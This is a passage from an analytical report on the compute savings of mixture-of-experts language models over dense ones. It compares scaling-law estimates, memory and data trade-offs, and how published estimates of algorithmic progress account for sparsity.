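| 1 in 8 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 32 | 6 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The difference in granularity widens the disagreement rather than explaining it. Abnar and colleagues used experts at least twice as wide as the widest in Tian and colleagues' granularity tests, and Tian and colleagues' law predicts a smaller saving from experts that large.

The dense baseline is a more likely explanation. Abnar and colleagues chose among three learning rates but used the same batch size, 1,024 sequences, for every model. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, each batch had about 2.1 million tokens, the largest size that Tian and colleagues considered in their search. Since dense models do best with smaller batches than MoE models do, this choice probably hurt the dense models' performance more, which would raise m. Error in the fitted formula may also account for some of the difference.

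In experiments published in 2024, Ludziejewski and colleagues found a saving of more than tenfold. Tian and colleagues point out that those experiments used a sparser design, with one expert in 64 active rather than one in 32, and the same training settings at every scale. At the low end of the range, a moderately sparse model with large experts has a multiplier of 2.2 in the table, close to the twofold figure of Gundlach and colleagues.

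Two models with the same activation ratio may not be comparable, because attention and other shared parts of the network also take compute. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* gives an example in which every model has 288 experts and uses eight per token. Three of these models require nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token, but their total parameters range from 5.3 billion to 10 billion. An estimate of m therefore applies to a whole design, and a phrase such as "1-in-32 sparsity" leaves out much of what determines m.

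### Whether the multiplier grows with compute

Analysts want m for training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, but most of the experiments used less than 10²¹, so they have to extrapolate. Artetxe and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models shrank with scale, but Tian and colleagues found that it grew.

In Tian and colleagues' law, the multiplier of a model with a 3.1% activation ratio rises by a factor of 1.26 for each tenfold increase in compute. This means the sparse power law above is about 10% steeper than the dense one. For a granularity of 12, m is 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.2 at 10²². At 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, it would be about 13.

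The decline that Artetxe and colleagues saw probably occurred because they trained every model on 300 billion tokens, which became too few for the sparse models as they grew. Sparse models need more tokens per active parameter than dense ones. In Abnar and colleagues' isoFLOP curves at 10²¹ FLOP, the best dense model had about 20 tokens per parameter, and the best model at 95% sparsity had about 100 per active parameter. Artetxe and colleagues' smallest models had about 2,400 tokens per active parameter, which was plenty for both designs. Models with 6.7 billion active parameters had 45, which was still more than a dense model needed but too few for a sparse one.

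Tian and colleagues make the same criticism of a 2022 study by Clark and colleagues, which also used a fixed dataset and concluded that the advantage of MoE models fades beyond a certain scale. When Tian and colleagues increased the number of tokens with the compute budget, the advantage did not fade.

Abnar and colleagues' results are consistent with a multiplier that grows with the compute budget, but do not establish it. They found no significant difference between budgets in how steeply loss falls with sparsity. If sparsity lowers loss by the same amount at a larger budget, the multiplier must be higher there, because a dense model's compute must grow by a larger factor to achieve the same reduction. At 95% sparsity, their formula gives a multiplier of about 4.4 at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 4.9 at 10²⁰, but this increase is smaller than the formula's error.

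Theory offers a reason to expect a constant multiplier. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* derives an upper limit on the error of an MoE model. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, it has three terms:

N_active^(−2β/d) + N_active/n + Lℓk log(eM/k)/n.

Here n is the number of training examples, β measures how smooth the function to be learned is, and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. The model has L layers, processes sequences of ℓ tokens and uses k of its M experts for each token.

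The first term is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little data to fit them. Both depend on active parameters alone. The total number of experts appears only in the third term, inside a logarithm. When compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, the limit falls as C^(−β/(β+d)), as it does for a dense model. If real losses behaved like this limit, extra experts could change the constants a and b in the power laws above but not the exponents, and m would not depend on compute.

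But an upper limit on error does not rule out better results, and the paper's own experiments produced some. With four experts active, increasing the total from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. The limit can't explain this improvement, because it rises as experts are added. The paper suggests that experts specialise in ways the proof does not capture. At lower sparsity, with no more than eight experts for each active one, adding experts raised the loss. This agrees with the theory but not with the steady improvement that Abnar and colleagues found. The paper's models were small and by default used the same learning rate, so the larger and better-tuned experiments deserve more weight.

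The value of m probably grows with compute over the range that researchers have tested, but how far the growth continues is much less certain. DeepSeek-V3's training run was about ten thousand times larger than the largest run behind Tian and colleagues' law. Their fitted curves also have loss falling towards zero, which makes a long extrapolation less reliable because text is never fully predictable. If m grows to 13, the dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3's run is 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the figure for m = 6.

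### How the multiplier depends on the measure of performance

Under all of these laws, two models count as equally good if they have the same loss. Loss is convenient because it falls smoothly with compute, but users care about what a model can do, and two models with the same loss can have different abilities.

Abnar and colleagues tested whether loss predicts performance equally well for dense and sparse models. It did for tasks in language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but not for reading comprehension. On tests such as SQuAD, in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, sparser models made more errors than denser models with the same loss. They describe these as tasks that "presumably require more 'reasoning'" and suggest that sparse models do worse because they perform fewer operations on each token when they answer. The multiplier for such a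 task is lower than the one calculated from loss.

If that explanation is right, a sparse model could make up the difference by writing out more intermediate steps. They tested this on several Qwen1.5 models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using examples of different lengths to prompt longer or shorter answers. Each extra word in the answer raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for an MoE model with 2.7 billion active parameters, compared with 0.6 points for a dense model with 4 billion parameters and 0.4 points for one with 1.8 billion. They tested only one MoE model, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the disadvantage is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, as many recent models do.

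Ling-mini-beta scored slightly higher than the dense model on average, but much higher on some tests and much lower on others.

| Test | Dense model, 6.1 billion parameters | Ling-mini-beta, 0.85 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 59.7 | 57.0 |
| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Multi-LogiEval (logical reasoning) | 55.6 | 61.3 |
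| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Average of all tests | 44.0 | 45.5 |

The multiplier is above 7 for HumanEval-Plus and clearly below 7 for BBH. Ling-mini-beta did better than the dense model on RACE, MATH and one of the logic tests, so the results do not fit a simple rule that sparse models are worse at reasoning or reading comprehension. Some of the variation may be chance, because Tian and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

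The saving also depends on the kind of text. When Artetxe and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text like their training data, the sparse models matched dense models trained with 8 to 16 times as much compute. On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 other sources, the factor was only 2 to 4. On one of those sources, a set of mathematics problems, the largest sparse model was barely better than a dense model with similar compute.

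Further training can reverse the result. HellaSwag is a test in which a model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage. Without any training on the task, Artetxe and colleagues' MoE model with 207 billion parameters scored 70.5%, about the same as a dense model that took nearly four times as much compute. When they trained their smaller models on examples of the task, one MoE model's score fell to 42.2%, while the score of a dense model with 125 million parameters, trained with less than a tenth of the compute, rose to 50.7%. By this measure the multiplier is below 0.1. They used the same method to train both designs on the task and noted that MoE models might need a different one, so the figure reflects that method more than it reflects sparsity.

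Higher sparsity can also keep lowering the loss after it stops improving test scores. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) studied models in which the router can send a token to "null" experts that do nothing, so some tokens get less computation than others. With average computation held fixed, training loss fell steadily as the share of null experts rose, but the average score on ten benchmarks improved at first and then got worse. A developer who chose the sparsity by loss alone would have chosen too much, and an analyst who calculated the multiplier from loss would have counted an improvement that did not appear in the benchmark scores.

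## Whether the saving comes from a better method or from more memory and data

A sparse multiplier compares only the number of operations in two training runs. But a sparse model stores more parameters and moves more data between chips than a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token, and it may also train on more text. A developer who replaces operations with memory and text has not necessarily found a better method, just as a factory that replaces workers with machines has not necessarily become better at using either. Operations are the only input in the formula for effective compute, E = C × A, so any saving in operations raises A, whether it comes from a better method or from more memory and text.

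### A production function with three inputs

Economists describe this kind of trade with a production function, which gives the most output a producer can get from given inputs. For training a model it could be

Q = F(C, M, D),

where Q is performance, C the number of operations, M the number of parameters stored and D the amount of distinct text. (Training on the same text twice raises C but not D.) A better method shifts the function, so that the same C, M and D give a higher Q. Without any better method, a developer can still move along the function and reach the same Q with less C and more M or D.

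Suppose the function is

Q = T × C^(1/2) × M^(1/4) × D^(1/4),

where T stands for the quality of the method and the exponents are arbitrary. Three runs then reach the same performance:

| Run | T | C | M | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Old method, more memory | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| New method, more memory | 1.41 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The extra memory alone would have cut the operations from 4 to 2. The new method cut them from 2 to 1, so its contribution is a factor of 2. An analyst who compares only the first and last runs finds a fourfold saving and records A = 4.

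This problem is small for dense models. Their memory and arithmetic per token rise together, and larger budgets require more text in a fairly predictable proportion, so C can stand in for all three inputs. In sparse models, M can grow without a proportional increase in C.

### The saving at equal memory

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, provide enough data to trace such a function. They trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters, varied the number of experts from 1 to 32, and used one expert per token. For each number of experts they fitted a formula for the loss. With N for active parameters and D for training tokens, two of the formulas are

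dense: L = 30.36/N^0.1817 + 53.98/D^0.1965 + 1.364,

32 experts: L = 16.54/N^0.1557 + 234.7/D^0.2652 + 1.364.

The four models in the table all have a loss of 2.16, according to these formulas and the corresponding one for 8 experts. The first is the best dense model for 10²² FLOP.

| Model | Active parameters | Stored parameters | Training tokens | Operations (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
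| Dense | 18.8 billion | 18.8 billion | 89 billion | 1.0 × 10²² | 1 |
| 8 experts, same memory as the dense model | 3.4 billion | 18.8 billion | 330 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 1.5 |
| 8 experts, fewest operations | 9.8 billion | 55 billion | 88 billion | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 1.9 |
| 32 experts, fewest operations | 5.7 billion | 122 billion | 88 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 3.3 |

All three sparse models use the same routing method, so moving from one to another changes the mix of inputs but not the method. Going from the second row to the last cuts operations by a further factor of 2.2 but requires storing 6.5 times as many parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the dense model takes up 38 gigabytes and fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 32-expert model takes up about 245 gigabytes and needs at least four such chips.

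When the sparse model uses the same amount of memory as the dense model, the saving is only a factor of about 1.5, and the sparse model needs 3.7 times as many training tokens. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest run behind the formulas used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the model in the second row has more tokens per active parameter than any model in the experiments.

Ludziejewski and colleagues also tested the equal-memory case directly. They trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and MoE models with 2 and 4 experts and the same total parameters, each with the same amount of compute. The MoE models used 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, so they could train on more tokens, and they reached a lower loss. In one matched pair, the dense model trained on 12 billion tokens and the 4-expert model on 31 billion. According to the fitted formulas, the difference in loss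 between them corresponds to a compute saving of a factor of about 1.2.

A fixed memory limit becomes more restrictive as training budgets grow. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to fit on one 80-gigabyte chip, together with the working memory for 16,000 tokens. The best number is 32 or more for a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, 16 for 10²², 8 for 10²³, and 1 (a dense model) for 10²⁴. With eight chips, the best number at 10²⁴ FLOP is 16. This is strong evidence for the objection, because sparsity keeps saving operations at larger budgets only if memory grows as well.

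### Equal memory, compute and text

Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) aimed to hold all three inputs equal in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They first searched for a good MoE design, then trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. Within each group, they kept the total number of parameters fixed and varied the share active for each token.

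With 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the 2-billion-parameter MoE models beat the dense one when each token used between about 15% and 48% of the parameters, and did best at about 20%. The best MoE model's error on held-out text was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of the dense model with the same compute, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute multiplier of about 1.4, close to the 1.5 in the table above. The best MoE model was trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with the same compute.

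Li and colleagues also gave the sparse models only as much distinct text as the dense ones, repeating it for 1.7 to 8.3 passes. The sparse models' error on held-out text rose only slightly and stayed below that of the dense models. By this measure the production function has shifted, since a sparse model did better with the same operations, memory and distinct text.

The results are less favourable on test scores. After further training on example answers, the best 7-billion-parameter MoE model scored 32.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The version trained on repeated text scored 24.6%, about what guessing would give with four options. Li and colleagues report that repetition did little harm to reasoning, and the average over their three reasoning tests rose. But only one of the three scores improved, with MuSR rising from 35.6% to 48.9% while the other two fell. The dense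 model in this comparison had nearly twice the compute and nearly twice the text, so its scores cannot show which design is better with equal inputs.

Another weakness is that Li and colleagues took the learning rate and batch size for both designs from a single formula, which depends only on total parameters and tokens. Tian and colleagues found that the two designs need different batch sizes, so the formula may have favoured one of them.

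DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters on each token, well below the 20% optimum. In the experiments with 2 billion parameters, a model that sparse would have done worse than a dense model with the same memory, but the best share may be lower in larger models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a Tencent study based on 446 experiments, found that the best share falls as total parameters grow. Abnar and colleagues found the same, and in their experiments dense models were best at most budgets when the total was below about 500 million parameters. Li and colleagues saw no change between 2 and 7 billion parameters and suggest that Abnar and colleagues trained their larger models too briefly, but they accept that the optimum might shift in models far larger than 7 billion.

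### How much text a sparse model needs

In both equal-memory comparisons, the sparse model needs more training data than the dense one, mostly because of the memory limit. If it can't store more parameters than the dense model, it has fewer active parameters and needs more training tokens to compensate. Without that limit, it needs about as many tokens as the dense model it replaces.

The reason lies in how the best ratio of tokens to active parameters changes. Write r for this ratio. Since C = 6 × N_active × D, the number of tokens is D = √(Cr/6). A sparse run that matches a dense one with m times less compute therefore needs

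√(r_sparse / (r_dense × m))

times as many tokens. If sparsity raises r by the same factor m, the expression equals 1. The run then saves operations by having fewer active parameters, and saves no text at all.

The measurements fit this pattern fairly well. In the isoFLOP curves of Abnar and colleagues, r and the multiplier are both about five times as high at 95% sparsity as for dense models. The formulas of Ludziejewski and colleagues fit less regularly. A 32-expert model needs 1.8 times as many tokens to match the best dense model for 10²⁰ FLOP, but the factor falls to 1.3 at 10²¹ FLOP and 1.0 at 10²².

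Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens by the 6ND formula. With m = 6, a sparse replacement would need only 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 68 billion active parameters, but it would still need the same number of tokens.

The data part of the objection is therefore weak for large runs with plenty of memory, which have replaced operations with memory rather than text. But a developer who spends the saved operations on a better sparse model will need more text, which matters if text becomes scarce.

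### Charging for memory and communication

The number of stored parameters is only a rough measure of how much hardware a sparse model needs. A developer rents chips by the hour, and each chip comes with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed connection to the others. Hardware time therefore accounts for operations, memory and communication in a single unit.

Sarkar and colleagues set the budget in hardware time. They use the chip-hour formula to calculate how many operations a cluster can deliver, after subtracting the time lost to failures and other interruptions. Utilisation depends on the model's design, so two designs with the same chips and deadline get different numbers of operations. They predict each design's utilisation with a performance model calibrated with measurements on Nvidia's B200 chips.

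On 512 chips, each operation takes an estimated 1.7 times as long in the sparsest design as in the least sparse one. Splitting the experts into smaller ones raises the time by up to 2.7 times. In an example with 32 chips and five days, the sparsest design in the range looks best when only operations are counted, but the cluster could not complete that run in time. The best design it could complete was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design trained for the same five days.

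Even so, the best designs remained very sparse. The best design found for 256 chips and 20 days has 14.5 billion active parameters and leaves 95.6% of its parameters unused on each token. Training it for that time would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations, while a denser design would take 1.9 × 10²³ and end with a higher loss. Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and training times of 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%. Accounting for memory and communication reduces the benefit of extreme sparsity but does not remove the benefit of sparsity.

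These results do not give a multiplier over a dense model, because the search began at 70% sparsity. The 20-day prediction is also for a run about 150 times larger than any used to fit the loss formula. Sarkar and colleagues did train four of the designs at a smaller scale, and the order of the measured utilisations matched the prediction. Of the two sparsest designs, one had the lower loss for most of the run when they plotted loss against operations, but the other overtook it much earlier when they plotted loss against hardware time. By the end, the gap between the two was small enough to be noise.

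Memory also costs money after training. To generate text, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory at every step. A dense model reads each parameter once for a whole batch of users, but a sparse model's router spreads the batch across many experts, so each expert's parameters serve only a few users. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) gives a test for when this makes the sparse model read more. Let s be the share of experts that each token uses and q the size of an equally good dense model relative to the sparse model's active parameters. If q × s is below 1, the sparse model reads more feed-forward parameters per token than the dense one. DeepSeek-V3 has s = 1/32, so with q = 6 the product is 0.19, and it reads about five times as many as the equally good dense model.

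One calculation is that, for texts of 128,000 tokens, an equally good dense model would generate text 4.5 times as fast as DeepSeek-V3. This applies when memory limits speed. With short texts and large batches, arithmetic limits speed instead, and Epoch AI calculates that a sparse model then gets the full benefit of its fewer active parameters. When users want fast answers to short prompts, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a model with one expert in eight active costs about as much to serve as a dense model half its total size. Effective compute covers only training, so it leaves out these serving costs.

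### The case for crediting the method

The objection assumes that a developer could have used the extra memory without the new method. In the numerical example, the old method needed half as many operations once it had four times the memory. But under a fixed budget, a dense model above the best size has too few tokens to train on, and its loss rises. A developer with a dense model therefore has no use for spare memory, and the case in the example's middle row does not occur.

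How much of the gain comes from the router and how much from memory therefore depends on which the developer adds first. The 32-expert model, for example, saves a factor of 3.3. If the developer adds memory first, the dense model gains nothing, and the whole saving comes from the router. If the developer adopts the router first and keeps memory fixed, the router saves a factor of 1.5, and adding memory then saves a further factor of 2.2. The total is 3.3 in either order, and the measurements can't show which order is right.

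The history of routing may help show whether the saving comes from a better method or from more memory. Chips with spare memory were of little use for achieving this saving until someone found a way to route tokens. Jacobs and colleagues combined a gating network with a set of experts in 1991, but Shazeer and colleagues made the idea work in very large networks only in 2017. Routing still takes careful engineering, not just more memory. Sarkar and colleagues started from the load-balancing method used in DeepSeek-V3 and still needed several changes to keep training stable. They rescaled the router's parameters at every step, changed how the scores adjust, and added random noise so that experts just below the cut-off sometimes received tokens.

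Other accepted advances also depended on inputs that were already available. The transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which suits graphics chips much better than a recurrent network's one-at-a-time processing. Gundlach and colleagues still count its whole gain over recurrent networks as algorithmic. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Training smaller models on more data saved compute, and researchers generally treat this change as an algorithmic advance.

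FlashAttention is a less useful precedent. It computes the same attention result while moving less data to and from memory. Its benefit is mainly faster operations, so it belongs under compute rather than in A.

A critic can answer that these precedents show only what analysts usually do, and that analysts may have given too much credit in those cases too. The comparison with the transformer is also imperfect, because Gundlach and colleagues measured only the saving in operations, not the benefit of parallel processing. The stronger argument for crediting the method is that dense models could not have used the memory at all.

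### How much of the gain to credit

If the strict version of the objection is right, only the saving at equal memory counts as algorithmic. For the 32-expert model, that saving is a factor of 1.5 out of the total 3.3, or about a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Even this share may be too high, because the equal-memory model needs 3.7 times as much text, or several passes through the same text. If the reply is right, the whole factor of 3.3 is algorithmic, because the memory was of no use to a dense model.

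The reply is convincing for the first move from dense to sparse models but much less so for later increases in sparsity. Suppose a developer adopts a router with 8 experts and saves a factor of 1.9, then moves to 32 experts with the same router and saves a further 1.7. At the second step, the method for turning memory into performance already exists. The developer stores 2.2 times as many parameters and gets the gain that the existing production function predicts. That step is a movement along the function, so the algorithmic part of the combined 3.3 is 1.9. If the larger number of experts also required a better way to balance the load, some of the second gain is also due to the method. Measuring that part would require comparing the old and new routers with the same number of experts and the same memory.

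## How published estimates of algorithmic progress treat sparse models

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress either by fitting a trend to data on existing models or by training old and new designs themselves. In a fitted trend, the parameter or compute figures determine how the saving from sparsity is counted, even if nobody chose that treatment deliberately. In an experiment, the saving appears only if the researchers train a sparse model. The main experimental studies have not trained one. One study takes a figure for MoE models from the literature, and another leaves them out.

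### Parameter counts in a fitted trend

The estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a scaling law for dense transformers,

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the size of the training dataset in tokens, and E the loss that would remain however large N and D became. (In the version they relied on, E is zero, because their data were too noisy to estimate it.) To add progress over time, they replaced N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data:

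N_eff = N × e^(g_N t),

D_eff = D × e^(g_D t).

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If g_N is positive, the same number of parameters achieves more each year, as if the model had grown. Because training compute is about 6ND, better methods raise effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years. The fitted values are about 0.06 for g_N and 0.90 for g_D, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or just under nine months. Ho and colleagues' median estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of their paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

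They also tried a scaling law that used only total compute, but it gave halving times of one to five months and predicted the performance of new models far less accurately. Their estimate therefore depends on the parameter count entered for each model, and a sparse model has two, total and active.

The sample came from more than 400 models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 of them had all the information the scaling law requires. The paper does not say whether any of these are MoE models. It excludes models that look up documents, models that developers compressed or pruned, and models trained to imitate a larger one, because these techniques can change the best ratio of parameters to data. Sparsity also changes that ratio, but the paper does not list MoE models among its exclusions. Ho and colleagues measured each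 model's size by the parameter count reported in its own paper, which for an MoE model is usually the total count.

Suppose the sample included an MoE model with 10 billion active and 160 billion total parameters, which performed as well as a typical dense model from the same date with 40 billion parameters and the same training data. With a halving time of eight months, a factor of 4 equals 16 months of progress.

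| Parameters entered as N | Size of the equally good dense model | Apparent efficiency | Position on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion (active) | 40 billion | 4 times better | 16 months ahead |
| 160 billion (total) | 40 billion | 4 times worse | 16 months behind |

The scaling law has no term for sparsity, so any difference between sparse and dense models is absorbed by the time trend or the error term. If researchers count only active parameters, recent mixture-of-experts (MoE) models make the time trend steeper, and the savings from sparsity count as algorithmic progress. Counting total parameters instead makes progress look slower.

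The saving from sparse models is too small to account for much of the published trend. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their halving time to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Even if the whole field had moved from dense to sparse models over that period, with a sparse multiplier of 6 and every model entered by its active parameters, removing the effect of sparsity would leave a gain of about 3,700-fold. The halving time would rise from eight months to just under ten, well inside the confidence interval. The real effect must be smaller, because 127 of the models in the sample are not transformers.

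The fitted rates also show little sign of efficiency gains from sparse models. When only active parameters are counted, sparsity should make each counted parameter more productive and so raise g_N, the rate of progress in parameter efficiency. But nearly all the estimated progress is in g_D, the rate for data efficiency. This is only weak evidence, because the data barely distinguish between the two rates, and raising one while lowering the other fits almost as well.

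A larger doubt concerns the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, correcting for differences between developers might reduce the growth rate to as little as one-ninth of the estimate.

An analyst could estimate the efficiency gain from sparsity separately by treating MoE models as Ho and colleagues treated the transformer. They added to their scaling law a factor that applied only to transformers, and found that it lowered the loss by 4.6%, equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute. A similar factor for MoE models, with N defined as active parameters, would remove the gain from the time trend. Estimating that factor would require a sample with enough MoE models of different sizes.

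### Compute figures for released models

More recent models need different tests, because new models soon score close to the maximum on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k ln F + b.

The slope k shows how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but used the same methods. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, all of them dense, and the average slope was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. An x-fold increase in compute adds k ln x to capability, so the annual gain is equivalent to multiplying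 compute by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This figure is very uncertain. The slope from LLaMA 2 alone gives a 4-fold gain per year, the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, and the confidence intervals across all three families run from 1 to 50.

This equation has no term for sparsity either, so whether the saving counts as algorithmic progress depends on how the analyst measured F. If F counts active operations, as in Epoch AI's guide, the saving raises b and so counts as algorithmic progress. Switching from dense to sparse models with a multiplier of 6 would raise b by 0.168 × ln 6 ≈ 0.30, about a year of measured progress. With a multiplier of 3, b would rise by 0.18, or about seven months.

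A one-off saving affects a trend over a few years more than one over a decade. The capability data start in 2023 and cover roughly three years. If all the leading models had been dense at the start and sparse with a multiplier of 6 at the end, sparsity would have contributed a factor of about 1.8 a year. Without it, the annual gain would be about 3.2 instead of 6. The factor of 1.8 is an upper limit, because some leading models may already have been sparse in 2023. Ho and colleagues mention a rumour that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, was an MoE model.

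Developers often do not publish a model's size or the amount of data they trained it on. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark performance, as it explains in its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such an estimate reflects the compute that other models needed for similar scores. If those models are dense, the estimate is in effect a dense-equivalent count, and the saving from sparsity goes into F instead of b. If some are sparse, the saving is split between F and b. Any other improvement in the developer's methods also goes into F, so the estimate cannot show how efficient the model is. A trend that mixes these estimates with counts of active operations treats the saving from sparsity differently from one model to the next.

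Ho and colleagues were more careful about distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. They left known distilled models out of the main analysis because the compute of the final training run excludes what was spent on the larger model. Including them lowered the estimate only slightly, to about 5 times a year. Sparse models have no such uncounted compute, so there is no reason to exclude them. But an analyst could run a similar check by estimating the trend with active-operation counts and again after multiplying each sparse model's compute by an estimate of m.

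Even a large sparse multiplier explains only a small part of the progress in the fastest estimates. Epoch AI's newsletter puts overall progress, including improvements after the main training run, at around 10 times a year, and notes that this implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. A sparse multiplier of 6 would account for about 13% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The newsletter suggests that much of the rest comes from better data and from a few methods whose benefits grow with compute.

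### A twofold gain taken from the literature

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual innovations. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters that used current methods, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were small. For example, a newer way of encoding token positions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17.

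The gains also overlapped. Based on separate measurements of four changes made since 2017, undoing all four should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33.

They then trained models of different sizes to see which gains grow with compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading recurrent design before it, grew quickly. The benefit of balancing model size and data correctly, which they calculated from published scaling laws, also grew quickly. The gains over an LSTM, extrapolated to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, are as follows.

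| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Other innovations | 2.6 |
| All together | 3,360 |

MoE models belong in the third row. Gundlach and colleagues used a factor of 2 from the literature instead of training any, because routing is hard to set up and measure in very small models. That factor probably makes up most of the 2.6, since the remaining 1.3 is close to the 1.33 they measured for the four other changes. The whole saving from sparsity is therefore in A, as a factor that does not depend on compute.

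The 22,000-fold gain is about 6.5 times as large as the 3,360-fold gain. It also took nine years rather than eleven (2012 to 2023), so the annual rates differ by more than the totals suggest. The larger gain works out to about 3 times a year, and the smaller to 2.1 times a year.

The evidence for the factor of 2 is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite five sources:

- A 2021 study of image models found a gain of slightly less than 2.
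- A 2024 paper on models with very many experts included isoFLOP comparisons, which suggest a gain well below 2.
- Li and colleagues found that MoE models came close to dense models trained with about twice the compute.
- A 2024 paper on an open MoE model reported a larger gain, but without a controlled isoFLOP comparison.
- A 2023 comparison of many designs found similar scaling for sparse and dense models, with noisy results.

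One objection is that studies without proper isoFLOP comparisons underestimate the saving. If researchers train a sparse and a dense model with the same number of active parameters on the same tokens, the dense model may get the right amount of data and the sparse model too little. Abnar and colleagues avoided this problem by running isoFLOP experiments, and found multipliers of about 3 to 6, depending on sparsity.

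The objection applies to some of the five sources, but not to the 2024 isoFLOP comparisons, which still gave a low figure. The result from Li and colleagues is instead low because it compares models with equal memory. The figure of 6 may be too high, since the batch size in those experiments probably favoured sparse models.

Changing the factor has a simple effect on the total.

| Factor for MoE | Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | Gain per year | Remaining gap to 22,000 |
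|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,360 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5,040 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 10,080 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

With a factor of 6, the total is at most about 10,000. It could be lower, because the sparse saving may overlap with the other gains.

A factor of 6 is too high for a period that ends in 2023, because it comes from experiments published in 2025 that chose the best model size and amount of data separately for each level of sparsity. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers have only recently found better ways to scale the number of experts, and they place that work outside their period. For dense models, they count the gain from balancing model size and data as a separate innovation, made after the transformer. The corresponding gain for sparse models should also count from when developers learned how to achieve it.

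Evidence from the period suggests a factor between 2 and 4. The MoE models that Artetxe and colleagues trained in 2021 had multipliers of 2.3 to 3.9 at the three smaller sizes. The law that Tian and colleagues fitted gives about 3 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for a simple design with large experts, one in eight of them active. With a factor of 3, the total gain is about 5,000.

The extrapolation from LSTMs is a much larger source of error. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and extrapolating to 2023 budgets greatly magnifies any small error in the slope of either curve. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Using 6 instead of 2 for MoE only triples the total.

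### How the reference method changes the rate

Gundlach and colleagues find that the measured efficiency gain from sparse models depends on the reference method. If a developer trained an MoE transformer every year, with more compute each time but no new methods, the models' efficiency gain would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at a factor of 2 relative to a dense transformer.

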